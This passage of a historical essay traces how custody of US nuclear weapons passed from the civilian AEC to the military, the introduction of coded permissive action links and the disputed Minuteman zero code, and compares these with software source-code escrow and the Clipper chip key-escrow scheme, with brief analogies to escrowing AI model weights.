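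The Defense Department's supporting paper, *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, began from the premise that atomic weapons "are not basically different from other weapons", the opposite of what Truman had told the service secretaries in 1948. If the premise was right, a bomb was one part of a system that also included an aircraft, a crew and a war plan, and it made no sense for another agency to keep that part. The department also complained of duplicated work and of having to reach agreement at every level of two parallel lines of authority. It added that to arrange the stockpile to suit the war plans, the military had to reveal sensitive information about those plans to people who had no need to know it.

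On 20 June 1953, with the agreement of the AEC's chairman and the Secretary of State, Eisenhower authorised a smaller transfer, limited to as many capsules as there were non-nuclear assemblies already deployed. It covered only ships and bases where the United States could store weapons without asking another government, and the first capsules went to Guam and to carriers in the Atlantic and the Pacific. The AEC chronology explains that the assemblies would be of no use unless capsules were readily available. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs had said that aircraft could bring the capsules when needed, and the AEC had kept them under that arrangement. By 1953 the separation of capsules from assemblies had become the argument for transferring them.

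Weapons next moved to bases in the United States. The Joint Chiefs wanted bombs stored where the bombers were, and by October 1954 the Defense Department's requests covered about 45% of the stockpile. Lewis Strauss, now the AEC's chairman, recommended that the commission keep custody of the weapons even after they moved to military bases. His commission instead agreed with Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, that custody should pass to the military.

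On 1 December 1954 Eisenhower approved the plan and determined that atomic weapons would go to bases overseas and in the United States to the extent that military readiness required. He wrote that he would separately direct the number of weapons for each transfer. Wilson's instructions to the Joint Chiefs were looser and mentioned further presidential approval only for additional components to meet later schedules. Nobody seems to have objected to the difference.

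### The exception for the largest bombs

The AEC opposed the transfer of thermonuclear weapons, which were far more powerful than the bombs it had already given up. In August 1955 Eisenhower partly agreed. The military could move these weapons to its bases and ships, but the AEC would keep custody of any with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. (The Defense Department's history dates his decision to August 29 and the AEC chronology to August 20.)

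So the AEC had to send civilians to live on bomber bases and warships. Under interim rules of 6 September 1955, each base received a small AEC detachment, which kept the capsules in AEC-controlled structures or compartments and accompanied them whenever they were moved. Nobody could insert a live capsule into a bomb unless the AEC custodian approved and was present. This control was more physical than what the AEC had exercised at Site Baker.

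But the rules had large exceptions. In a local emergency, a senior commander could have the weapons loaded into bombers without their capsules, and both agencies agreed that this did not count as a transfer of custody. The custodians also relied mostly on the military's communications to reach their own headquarters.

The dual arrangement caused trouble, as Wilson explained to Strauss in April 1956. Ground crews had to put the capsule into a mechanism inside the bomb before they loaded the bomb into an aircraft. If they loaded a bomber before the President had approved a transfer, they would have to unload the bomb again to put the capsule in. If the bomber had to flee its base before they did so, it would be carrying an incomplete weapon and would have to land somewhere before it could attack. At sea, the presence of an AEC civilian could reveal to an enemy what a ship was carrying, even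 if he had a good cover story. Wilson thought the dual arrangement served no real purpose. He proposed that military officers act as the AEC's agents, since they would obey orders about the weapons as reliably as civilians would.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Defense Department agreed in June 1956 to remove the civilian custodians from ships, aircraft and other vehicles. In November Eisenhower directed the AEC to do the same at every other base that held the large bombs, and a new agreement put this into effect in February 1957. An officer, usually the commander of the base or ship, replaced the civilians as "Designated Atomic Energy Commission Military Representative" and acted for both the AEC and the Defense Department. He needed separate authorisation from each to transfer a weapon in peacetime. The AEC therefore still had a veto on paper, but it relied on the officer who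 would receive the weapon to enforce it.

### Automatic release

The AEC also still held a large part of the stockpile in storage. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays in getting and relaying authorisation to hand it over, even without enemy interference, although Dean had written in 1952 that an emergency handover would cause no delay. The Department of Defense (1956) and the AEC asked Eisenhower in a joint letter on 23 March 1956 to make the handover automatic. They described it as a preparatory step that "does not in any way imply authority to use the weapons". Eisenhower approved on 4 April, and the two agencies worked out the details.

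The result was the closest thing in this history to a modern escrow agreement, with release conditions, events on which the custodian had to hand over what it held. The Atomic Energy Commission and Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* (1956) listed three:

- a major attack by the Soviet Union, China or an ally of theirs on American forces overseas, or on allied forces
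- an open attack of any kind on the United States
- an air defence alert, or a warning of level yellow or red, from the head of Continental Air Defense Command or someone above him

Seven other senior commanders, among them the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the forces in Europe and the Pacific, could declare an emergency under the first two conditions. The local commander then filled in a one-page certificate with a code word and gave it to the AEC custodian. If the code word was correct, the custodian had to release all the finished weapons in his charge immediately. For an air defence alert, the custodian did not need a code word. The President and the AEC's chairman would get a report once the transfer was under way. The weapons would go back to the AEC when the emergency ended, and the same commanders could declare it over.

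The custodian could check that a message was genuine but could not decide whether there was an emergency. The President had also given up that decision by turning his power to direct transfers "from time to time" into a standing order. A false alarm on the air defence network would have been enough to end civilian custody of every finished weapon, at least temporarily. The memorandum did not authorise anyone to fire the weapons, although in the same period Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to do so in certain circumstances.

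The AEC's chronology describes the spring 1956 decision as the end of any concerted effort by the commission to invoke the principle of civilian control.

### The last tenth

In 1958 the Defense Department asked for the high-yield bombs as well, and this time the AEC agreed. On 3 January 1959 Eisenhower approved giving the military custody of every weapon at its bases and on its ships, whatever the yield, and he ordered the transfer on 26 February. The AEC kept only a general reserve for the Joint Chiefs, stored at sites in the United States.

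The reserve shrank quickly. A revised memorandum that took effect in March 1960 dropped automatic transfer because so few weapons remained for it to cover. The Joint Chiefs or someone above them now had to order the release after a declaration of emergency. A regional commander could no longer trigger it alone, but the AEC still had no say in the decision. Eisenhower's allocations for fiscal years 1960 and 1961, the last of which he signed four days before leaving office, reduced the AEC's share to less than 10% of the stockpile.

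In May 1961 the AEC sent the Kennedy White House its history of the dispute. Belk passed on a short version, commenting that the AEC seemed to believe it should keep custody of nuclear weapons and had "chosen this rather poor way of saying it". He hoped somebody would explain the issues to the President more clearly. Kennedy left the AEC only the part of the reserve that remained after the military had received its share. Lyndon Johnson went further in June 1965, when the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 334* (1965) authorised the AEC to hand over weapons "on call by the Secretary of Defense or his designee", up to a set total. The plan left the AEC with 1,800 weapons, about 6% of the stockpile, and the AEC could use up to 400 of those to replace weapons the military had sent back for testing or modernisation.

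The AEC proposed the final transfer. On 11 July 1966 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Defense Department that the military should have custody of all finished weapons. The few the AEC still held were at eight storage sites that the Defense Department already ran, and giving them up would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. The two agencies spent the winter arguing about how to describe the AEC's remaining responsibilities in the letter to the President. The Defense Department worried that a written summary would turn the AEC's interpretation of them into dogma, and the agencies eventually agreed to leave it out. Johnson directed the transfer on 10 February 1967, eleven days after receiving Seaborg's letter to him, and the agencies signed a new stockpile agreement in March. About a year later, Nitze and Seaborg told Johnson in *FY 1969–70 Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the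 AEC was now handing over warheads as it finished making them.

### Why custody moved

Wellerstein gives three explanations for why custody passed to the military, and he thinks they were connected: the strategic situation became more dangerous, the AEC fought less hard, and newer weapons were difficult to store in parts. The transfers support some of these explanations more than others.

War and the fear of war clearly account for what Truman did in 1950 and 1951. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, concluded that the government had rigidly defended civilian custody at first and then relaxed it "with surprising speed" because of operational needs and the Soviet threat. The principle did change quickly, but the AEC still held nearly all the weapons at the start of 1953. Most of them moved between 1954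 and 1961, after the fighting in Korea had stopped. By then American strategy had changed. In the autumn of 1953 Eisenhower's government decided to rely on nuclear weapons against all but the most minor aggression, and it came to regard them as available in wartime like other munitions. A President who planned to use nuclear weapons early and in large numbers had a good reason to put them next to the bombers. The Soviet threat was another reason, because it reduced the time for a decision from hours to minutes.

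The AEC's resolve weakened, though not steadily. Lilienthal fought hard for custody because he believed that the habits of an agency's first years would determine what it could do later. Wellerstein suggests that Lilienthal's successors either thought the matter less important or trusted the military more. Dean offered the Joint Chiefs capsules in April 1951 but opposed a complete transfer in 1952. Strauss lost the support of his colleagues in 1954, and a year later the commission held out over thermonuclear weapons and won its exception. The commission's resistance could delay a transfer if the President was willing to listen, but it could not have done much more, because section 6 let him overrule the commissioners or, as in April 1951, decide without them.

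New weapon designs came too late to explain most of the change in policy. Some bombs of the early 1950s, such as the Mark 5, let the crew insert the capsule during the flight, which made it easy to keep the capsule and the rest of the bomb in separate hands. Later "sealed-pit" weapons had the fissile core built in, so whoever held the weapon held all of it. But the decisions of 1950 to 1955 mainly concerned weapons with removable capsules, and so did the quarrel over the largest bombs, whose capsules the AEC's custodians were guarding. The sealed weapons in Eisenhower's plan of January 1959 were for air defence and for use against submarines, and he gave up the last exception in the same plan.

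Wellerstein goes further and argues that the policy shaped the weapons' design as well as being shaped by it. If the government had cared most about civilian custody, he writes, the weapons could have been designed for it. Instead, the designers' customers wanted a weapon ready to fire, and nobody with the power to insist on a separable weapon asked for one. By the 1960s the choice was hard to reverse because warheads sat on missiles in silos and submarines. Crews had only minutes to launch, and an AEC custodian holding a separate part would have slowed them down. The AEC gave up the 1,800 weapons in storage, which were not on missiles, for a different reason. They were too few to justify the staff.

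Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, describes the same events in terms of two kinds of civilian control. Under assertive control, civilians keep some practical means of preventing the military from using a weapon without permission. Under delegative control, they leave the weapon with the military and rely on officers to follow orders. Both are meant to ensure that a nuclear weapon works whenever the President orders its use and never goes off otherwise. In *Guarding the guardians* (1992), Feaver identifies a breach in assertive control in 1950–52, a change to delegative control in 1953–58, and a resurgence of assertive control in 1959–62.

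The first two periods fit the record of custody well. Truman made exceptions, and Eisenhower made them the normal arrangement. The resurgence does not fit, since the military's share rose in those years from about 82% to more than 90%, and no later President took back a significant part of the stockpile. If civilians reasserted control after 1959, they must have done it by other means, the most important of which were the coded locks of the 1960s. Feaver's distinction is useful here because it separates custody from control over use, which Lilienthal had treated as one thing. A civilian agency can keep the military from using weapons by holding them, but a device on a weapon that the military holds can also prevent its use.

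### What the President kept and what went

One can seriously argue that the change in custody mattered little, because only the President could order a nuclear attack before 1950 and the same was broadly true afterwards. The Agreed Concepts said so in 1952, and the AEC and the Defense Department repeated in 1956 that a transfer gave nobody permission to fire. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes presidential authority as the solution to the problem of civilian control over nuclear weapons. The AEC's custody had also been weak for years. Dean had called it empty when the AEC still held every capsule, and by 1957 the AEC's representative on a warship was a naval officer.

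The President kept the decision to use nuclear weapons throughout these transfers. Before 1951, however, he could not act on that decision without first directing the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, to hand over the bombs, so the agency's head would know and could object. Dean, who headed the AEC, wanted it to keep some part in such decisions. Once there were complete weapons on Guam, Truman could have ordered an attack entirely through the military, and consulting Dean first would have been only a courtesy. CSIS regards civilian control as precarious, because a President may make concessions to military expertise. The AEC had been one of the few bodies that knew enough about the weapons to offer the President a different view.

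Civilian custody also protected against the use of nuclear weapons by people other than the President. An officer who had a bomb without its capsule could not cause a nuclear explosion, whatever he thought his orders were. If he had the whole bomb and it had no lock, the President's exclusive authority depended on his obeying the rule. The rule was strong in a disciplined force, and none of these sources describes an officer who broke it, but the country now relied on it for far more weapons in far more places.

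Wellerstein doubts that the AEC was an especially good guardian. He notes that it did not keep the stockpile to a reasonable size and could not have guaranteed that the military would never run amok. He still thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to treat the bomb as special in the early years, and suspects that a more casual attitude could have led to disaster in Europe or Asia. That is a counterfactual guess, as he seems aware. It concerns the years when the AEC's custody was closest to real, and it gives little support to the arrangements of 1956.

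By 1960 the dispute had shifted to allied forces. Some allied squadrons in Europe kept two aircraft on fifteen-minute alert, and these could carry American bombs as long as an American custodian kept the bombs under his control. The Defense Department's test of custody was now whether unauthorised access to a weapon would require force. That February, Representative Chet Holifield, acting chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, complained to the House of an "erosion of civilian control", which he blamed partly on gradual surrender to military pressure and partly on the large number of weapons. A week earlier, at a hearing about allied interceptors carrying American weapons, he had been willing to accept that a guard beside a parked aircraft was almost as good as a guard outside a bunker. But he said he had no doubt that the United States lost possession of the weapon once the aircraft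 took off.

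## Coded locks on weapons already in military hands

The American bombs were on allied aircraft because the United States had offered in December 1957 to keep nuclear warheads in Europe for its NATO allies' forces to use in a war. American detachments would hold the warheads, the host country would guard the sites against attack, and allied units would receive the warheads only when an American commander released them. The American armed forces, which were taking custody of the stockpile at home from the AEC, therefore took on something like the AEC's old role in Europe, keeping weapons that another force would have to fire.

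### Custody on somebody else's aircraft

Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred foreign governments from possessing American atomic weapons. When Congress relaxed other parts of the Act in 1958 to let allies have more information and equipment, defence officials assured it that nuclear components would stay apart from the aircraft or missiles meant to carry them. The word "custody" is not in the Act and, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), seems to have entered the discussion with the 1957 offer. The test for custody was whether unauthorised access would require force, but nobody specified how much.

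With slower weapons, the Americans could withhold a part, much as the AEC had once kept the capsules. During an alert, allied troops might mount a warhead on an Honest John, a short-range rocket, but the American custodian held the plug that armed it until he had an authenticated order. Larger missiles had to be ready too quickly for that. The Thor missiles in Britain and the Jupiters for Italy and Turkey stood with their warheads attached, and launching one took two keys, one held by an American officer and the other by an officer of the allied unit. The Defense Department argued that the American's power to block a launch gave the United States full possession of the warhead. James Ramey, who worked for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the United States had joint possession at most.

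By the summer of 1960, policymakers in Washington read the law on alert aircraft in three ways. Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, held that loading an American bomb onto an allied aircraft already made custody joint, and that Congress would have to amend the Act to allow it. Holifield held that American custody lasted until take-off. The Defense and State Departments believed that it continued even in flight, as long as the pilot followed carefully drawn rules of engagement. Anderson's reading was the most natural. A veto over firing limits how a weapon is used without settling who has it, and a few custodians on an allied base would have had trouble getting one back.

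### What the inspectors found

In November and December 1960, Holifield and four colleagues visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) reported on the trip to the new President, John F. Kennedy. In his letter of 15 February, Holifield called the custody system "fictional" and warned of unauthorised use and accidental detonation. In the full report, he and his colleagues complained that NATO's commander, the American general Lauris Norstad, had decided in January 1960 to put complete weapons on allied alert aircraft, and that nobody had told the committee promptly. Holifield later recalled that the Americans at one base depended on commercial telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

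The diplomats who had negotiated the agreements with the allies knew little more. A State Department memorandum of 28 February 1961 records that the Defense Department did not supply the technical details of custody until 30 January that year. Norstad had objected when State tried to send its own people to the bases, and Defense was now suggesting that the procedures should be left to the military commanders alone. The memorandum's author expected constant military pressure for greater readiness to weaken whatever rules existed. He wanted State to visit sample sites regularly, because nobody could judge an arrangement from the paperwork once warheads were mounted on missiles.

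Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, one of the scientists advising the committee, instead proposed putting an electronic device on the weapon. Americans would hold the master control, in case an ally's troops seized the weapon or its colonels revolted.

### A number in place of a guard

Engineers developed Agnew's idea into the permissive action link, a lock built into or attached to a nuclear weapon that blocks a step needed for detonation until someone enters the right code. Under the 1956 handover agreement, by contrast, an AEC custodian could have ignored the procedure and handed over a working bomb without the code word. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls codes like the 1956 code word authentication codes, and codes that unlock the weapon enabling codes. A crew with the weapon, the aircraft and even a valid order could not set the weapon off without the enabling code.

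Kennedy wondered whether American control of the weapons for allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, and he stopped sending more of them until plans for locks were under way. His decision on the locks came on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). It rested on a study by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, who listed four things a lock might do, each harder than the one before:

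- stop a single psychotic individual
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle
- keep a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it

Wiesner thought that existing precautions dealt at least partly with the lone psychotic. Full protection against seizure would need a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one yet. He believed the available equipment would still deter unauthorised use by troops who held the weapons.

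Wiesner estimated the cost of five programmes. The narrowest covered the Jupiters and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and the AEC thought it could finish the work by June 1963. The widest covered every nuclear weapon in the European theatre, including those for American forces and for aircraft on American carriers, and would take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the widest, and the government asked Congress for $23.3 million.

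The study did not specify who would hold the numbers. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold them, down to the American custodian standing beside the weapon. The lock could therefore give the President's headquarters a real veto if the numbers were kept there, but it would add little control if the custodian had them.

According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a State Department lawyer named Pender pointed out another limit, which was that a lock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon, though it would probably remove the main reason for doing so. He therefore doubted that it would end the quarrel with the Joint Committee. In September 1962 Holifield was still warning of an "illegal fiction" and asking the executive branch to change the law if it meant to go on sharing possession. The lock made the sharing less dangerous, but it did not settle the legal dispute,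 because section 92 was about possession and the bombs were still on allied aircraft.

### Whether the lock would open in time

Holifield said this at a closed meeting between the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) and General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who was about to take over from Norstad. Lemnitzer accepted that locks served a purpose where foreign troops might get hold of a weapon, but he was much more doubtful about locks on weapons wholly in American hands. He said communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and American troops might be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the code. He warned that a device rushed into service could leave the country "disarmed in effect".

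Wiesner had answered most of this in May. He argued that the equipment was simple and would not make the weapon less reliable. Getting the number to the unit was a problem of communication and management, and any headquarters that could transmit an order to fire could also transmit the number. If necessary, commanders could release the number to the custodian in the field and return to exactly the readiness they had before the locks.

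The reply is good on reliability but concedes a lot on readiness, because once the custodian has the number, the lock no longer restrains him or protects against anyone who can force him to reveal it. Commanders would be most tempted to release the numbers in a crisis, when unauthorised use was also most likely. The two men's more basic disagreement was about what should happen to a unit that had lost contact with its headquarters. Lemnitzer wanted it to be able to fight, but the lock was meant partly to stop it from using nuclear weapons on its own judgment.

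Holifield took Lemnitzer's side on American weapons. His subcommittee had recommended locks for all weapons in NATO Europe, but he now said the government had gone further than he expected by including weapons on American ships and in purely American hands. He wanted the locks used selectively, against spies, saboteurs and unstable allies. He mentioned the recent attempt to assassinate President de Gaulle and wondered who might govern France after him. Officials at the White House, State and Defense had told the committee they preferred to treat everyone alike.

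The armed forces did get something in return for the locks. Steven Bellovin (2004) explains in *The secret code is 00000000* that the Pentagon wanted short-range nuclear weapons close to the West German frontier, where a Soviet advance might overrun them or a desperate junior officer might fire one. The locks made that risk easier to accept because they made it safer to keep weapons where physical custody was weak.

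### How slowly the locks spread

In March 1963 the NATO programme received the highest national priority, as the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records, but it still ran far past Wiesner's date of August 1964. When two NATO members quarrelled in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the short-range weapons had no locks, and fitting them took about two more years. In 1981 roughly half of the American weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap for some bombs. The Navy did not lock its weapons at sea, where no foreign troops were nearby and a submarine might be hard to reach by radio. It relied on procedures that required many crew members to take part.

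The Minuteman missiles were a harder case. They stood in silos in the United States, where no ally could seize them, so a lock would restrain only Americans. In August 1963 the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* put off a decision until a feasibility study was ready. The missiles later received a coded control, though it was not strictly a permissive action link. Bellovin explains that a permissive action link is part of the warhead, while this device controlled the missile's launch.

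### Eight zeros

Bruce Blair said that for years the code for that device was 00000000. During his Air Force service from 1972 to 1974, he worked for a time in an underground bunker as a launch officer for ten Minuteman missiles, according to the National Park Service. In a 2004 essay, preserved in the blog post *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), he wrote that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missile force, had quietly set the locks to zeros to get round the safeguard. He said SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks delaying an authorised one. His checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. When Blair told Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, about this, McNamara demanded to know who had authorised it.

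The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Air Force whether the story was true. The reply, quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), was that a "code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) replied with documents. A technical manual of June 1973 shows a panel with eight dials that were normally to be set to zero. The launch checklist tells a crew member to turn a switch to enable the missiles, but has no step for entering a code first. A manual of March 1978 includes that step, which Blair says had not previously appeared in the series, begun in 1962. He also quotes SAC's own history for 1977, the year SAC replaced the panels, removed the enabling code from the launch centres and arranged for crews to receive it only with an order to launch. The aim was to eliminate each centre's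 "independent launch capability".

The Air Force's sentence may be narrowly true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to the equipment that signalled the missiles, so the signal itself may not have been eight zeros. But the SAC history shows that before 1977 the code, whatever its digits, was inside the launch centre. The evidence is strong for Blair's main point, that crews needed no code from outside, but his account of SAC's motive rests largely on his own word. Bellovin finds the zeros unsurprising, given how much the Pentagon feared that a fault would stop a launch. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds that senior generals distrusted Kennedy and took his order on locks as a sign that he distrusted them.

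A lock can restrain people who already possess a weapon, but only while someone else sets the code and keeps it from them. In Europe, a distant headquarters could do that. In the missile force, according to Blair, the organisation that held the missiles also chose the code and gave it to every crew. Encrypted weights would likewise be no safer with a developer that also kept the key. Bellovin notes that senior officers always had access to the codes, so even a properly set lock restrained the launch crews but not their commanders.

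Bellovin credits the change to Blair, who took the matter to Congress. Blair gives a different reason, and the SAC history supports him. SAC wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant longer hours, so it decided to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. It then needed a way to stop the other from launching alone. The codes for today's Minuteman III missiles come from the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. Crews therefore now depend on a code from outside the bunker, but both organizations are part of the Defense Department, and no civilian agency has the role the AEC once had.

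## Commercial escrow agents and the Clipper chip

Companies that depend on someone else's software often hire an escrow agent independent of both sides, whereas missile crews and the people who keep their codes belong to the same department. In 1993 the American government borrowed the term "escrow" from this business for a very different arrangement, in which two federal agencies would hold the keys to encrypted telephone calls.

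### What a software escrow agent does

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which computers can run. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains in a guide to British practice that suppliers normally give customers only the object code. This protects the supplier's secrets, but the customer cannot fix a fault or change the program. If the supplier goes bankrupt, a hospital could be left running its wards on a program that nobody can repair.

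Source-code escrow is a contract between a software supplier, its customer and an escrow agent. The supplier deposits a copy of the source code, and the agent gives it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, usually the supplier becoming insolvent or seriously failing to maintain the software. The standard agreements of NCC, a large British escrow firm, give the supplier 30 days to make the deposit. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*, written for software that customers use over the internet, allows 20 business days and requires another deposit after each new release.

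The agent also needs to know that the deposit would work. NCC's most basic check is to list the files, scan them for viruses and confirm that it can open them. Its most thorough check involves compiling the code at the customer's premises or an independent site to see whether it reproduces the program. The customer usually decides how much testing the risk justifies. The equivalent for an AI model would be to load the deposited weights and compare the model's answers with those of the developer's own copy.

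Disputes tend to be about whether a release event has happened. *Release Conditions Management*, by the escrow agent Escode, describes a written notice, a period for the supplier to respond, and an agreed way to approve or dispute the release. When the parties negotiate these terms, according to *Source Code Escrow*, a guide by Vaquill, which sells contract templates, customers want the agent to release the code as soon as they attest that the event has occurred, while suppliers want their own consent or an arbitrator's ruling first. A supplier that is failing its customers has little reason to consent, and arbitration takes time that a customer with broken software may not have.

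Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014) warns that a supplier may keep one deposit for many customers under a master agreement, and that the agreement's release events may differ from those a customer negotiated in its licence. Bankruptcy law can also interfere with escrow if it entitles the supplier's creditors to seize the code.

The arrangement exists for the customer's benefit, and the customer most often pays the agent. Like any deposit copy, it leaves the supplier free to do as it likes with its own software, but suppliers still rarely volunteer. Pinsent Masons thinks they are more likely to agree if they wrote the software for one customer or expect large fees. It cites Microsoft as a company that would never deposit the code of its mass-market products.

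An escrow meant to restrain an AI developer would reverse these roles. The developer would deposit its weights and later ask for them back in usable form, and the agent would sometimes have to refuse. Commercial agents have long experience of keeping code safe and handing it over on time, but their usual contracts never require them to stop a supplier from using its own product.

### A key in two halves

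In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted the call. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps (Blaze, 2011). Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative. He writes that the government persuaded AT&T to switch to it, partly by agreeing to buy a significant number of the new devices at over $1,000 each. The White House (1993) presented the NSA's chip, called Clipper, as a way to protect companies' secrets and private conversations while still letting the police listen to criminals.

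The government had a serious case for the Clipper chip. The chip used 80-bit keys, while the existing federal standard used 56-bit keys, so an eavesdropper trying every key would have nearly 17 million times as many to try. Manufacturers could export the chip to most customers, although the government usually refused export licences for strong encryption. The police would need the same legal authority for a wiretap as before. Nobody had to use the chip. Its supporters could also cite organised crime and terrorism cases in which wiretaps had been essential.

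*Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes how the Clipper chip worked. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, reviewed the system for the government, and Miles Smid managed it. Every chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation. Each chip also sent a short block of data for the police, which contained its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with its permanent key. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. A police machine with the family key could therefore read the serial number, but it needed the permanent key to decrypt the call.

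The government split each permanent key into two components. A computer produced a random string of bits, *K*<sub>1</sub>, as long as the key *K*, and then calculated

*K*<sub>2</sub> = *K* ⊕ *K*<sub>1</sub>

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 elsewhere. Combining *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub> with ⊕ gives back *K*. Somebody with only one component learns nothing about the key, because for every possible *K* there is a second component that would produce it. This is the simplest kind of threshold scheme, with two holders who must both take part.

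One set of key components went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the other to the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), the government chose these agencies because they could protect sensitive information and respond quickly to a wiretap request. With two agents, a burglar or a corrupt employee at one could not decrypt anything. Denning and Smid compared the arrangement to a bank vault with two combinations, each known to a different vice-president.

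Opening a safe at either escrow agency took two people. Officers from both agencies had to be in the room while technicians programmed the Clipper chips, and if one officer needed to step out, everybody had to leave. Each agency also kept copies of its key components at a backup site, since losing either component would make the key unrecoverable.

To get a key, an investigating agency had to certify that it had legal authority for a wiretap and state the source of that authority, its duration and the chip involved. A government lawyer had to confirm this. The escrow agents then had to release their key components, which their officers carried on floppy disks to the wiretap site. When the authority expired, the agency was to erase the key and send both escrow agents a confirmation. If no confirmation arrived, the escrow agents would tell the Justice Department. The designers planned to automate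 the process so that the agency could decrypt calls within two hours of presenting a valid certification.

Like the AEC's custodians under the 1956 agreement, the Clipper escrow agents could check that a request met the formal requirements but could not decide whether it was justified. This limit was more reasonable for the Clipper agents, since courts decided whether to allow a wiretap. The agents also had a way to notice if somebody kept a key too long, although in the system's first version they relied on the police to erase it. By mid-1994 they had not released a key for a real wiretap.

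### Two agents, one government

NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reported comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them against the plan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so they were not 298 independent opinions. Some objected that the government could not be an independent escrow agent, a concern that keeping the key components in two safes could not resolve. NIST replied that the technical benefits were "independent of the identity of the entities serving as key component escrow agents". That was true of the protection against an outside eavesdropper, but the critics were worried about the government itself.

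NIST, the Treasury and the FBI all belonged to the executive branch, so dividing the key protected callers from misconduct inside one agency but did much less to protect them from an administration that wanted both halves. The law professor Michael Froomkin argued in *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996) that Congress had never authorised the escrow system, and that the executive had issued the release rules without the usual public consultation. The executive could therefore change the rules at any time, perhaps without telling anyone. Section 6 of the 1946 Act had similarly left civilian custody of the bomb open to reversal by the executive, although Congress had written that clause.

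Callers could not enforce the rules for releasing keys. The Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) state that they create no substantive rights for people whose calls the government intercepts, and that violating them is no reason to exclude evidence from a trial. Froomkin concluded that the victim of an illegal wiretap could sue whoever tapped the line but apparently not the escrow agents, even if they had been negligent. He thought "escrow" was the wrong word because the arrangement served the police and not the callers, who could not even get back their own keys.

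### The flaw and the missing buyers

The NSA lent Blaze a card containing a more advanced version of the chip and told him he could publish what he found. In 1994 he showed that a user could make the chip send a false data block that the receiving chip would accept but the police could not use. The check meant to prevent this was too weak. The user would get the government's strong encryption without giving the government access. *The New York Times* ran the story at the top of its front page.

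NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the flaw did not help anyone listen to other people's calls, and that exploiting it took too long to be practical on the telephone. Government researchers had known that a determined user could defeat the access feature, and had accepted it. Anyone who wanted to avoid the police would more likely use a different encryption product. This was a fair defence of the chip's design, but the last point conceded a weakness in the policy. The government hoped that Clipper would become so cheap and common that even criminals would use it.

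AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the Clipper system, and by 1996 Froomkin was calling Clipper a curiosity. A related card for computers did better, because the Defense Department adopted it for its own messages. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. By then, software could encrypt communications at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required special hardware, and the growing database of keys would have been an attractive target.

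The administration next proposed that private companies hold the keys. Its draft rules of December 1995 required each agent to employ someone with a SECRET clearance, to carry insurance and, if in the United States, to be mainly American-owned. Large companies wanted to hold their own keys instead. Froomkin complained that the original proposal did not specify what an agent would owe a customer if it lost a key, an employee sold one, or it obeyed a warrant that turned out to be invalid. He also doubted that a private agent could afford to compensate a business whose secrets got out.

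By the end of the 1990s the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed its export rules for encryption. Police had still not lost the ability to wiretap by 2010, as some had feared they would. That year they encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps and got the evidence in all six. Blaze attributes this to investigators learning to get messages or keys from the computers at either end.

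### The 1997 report

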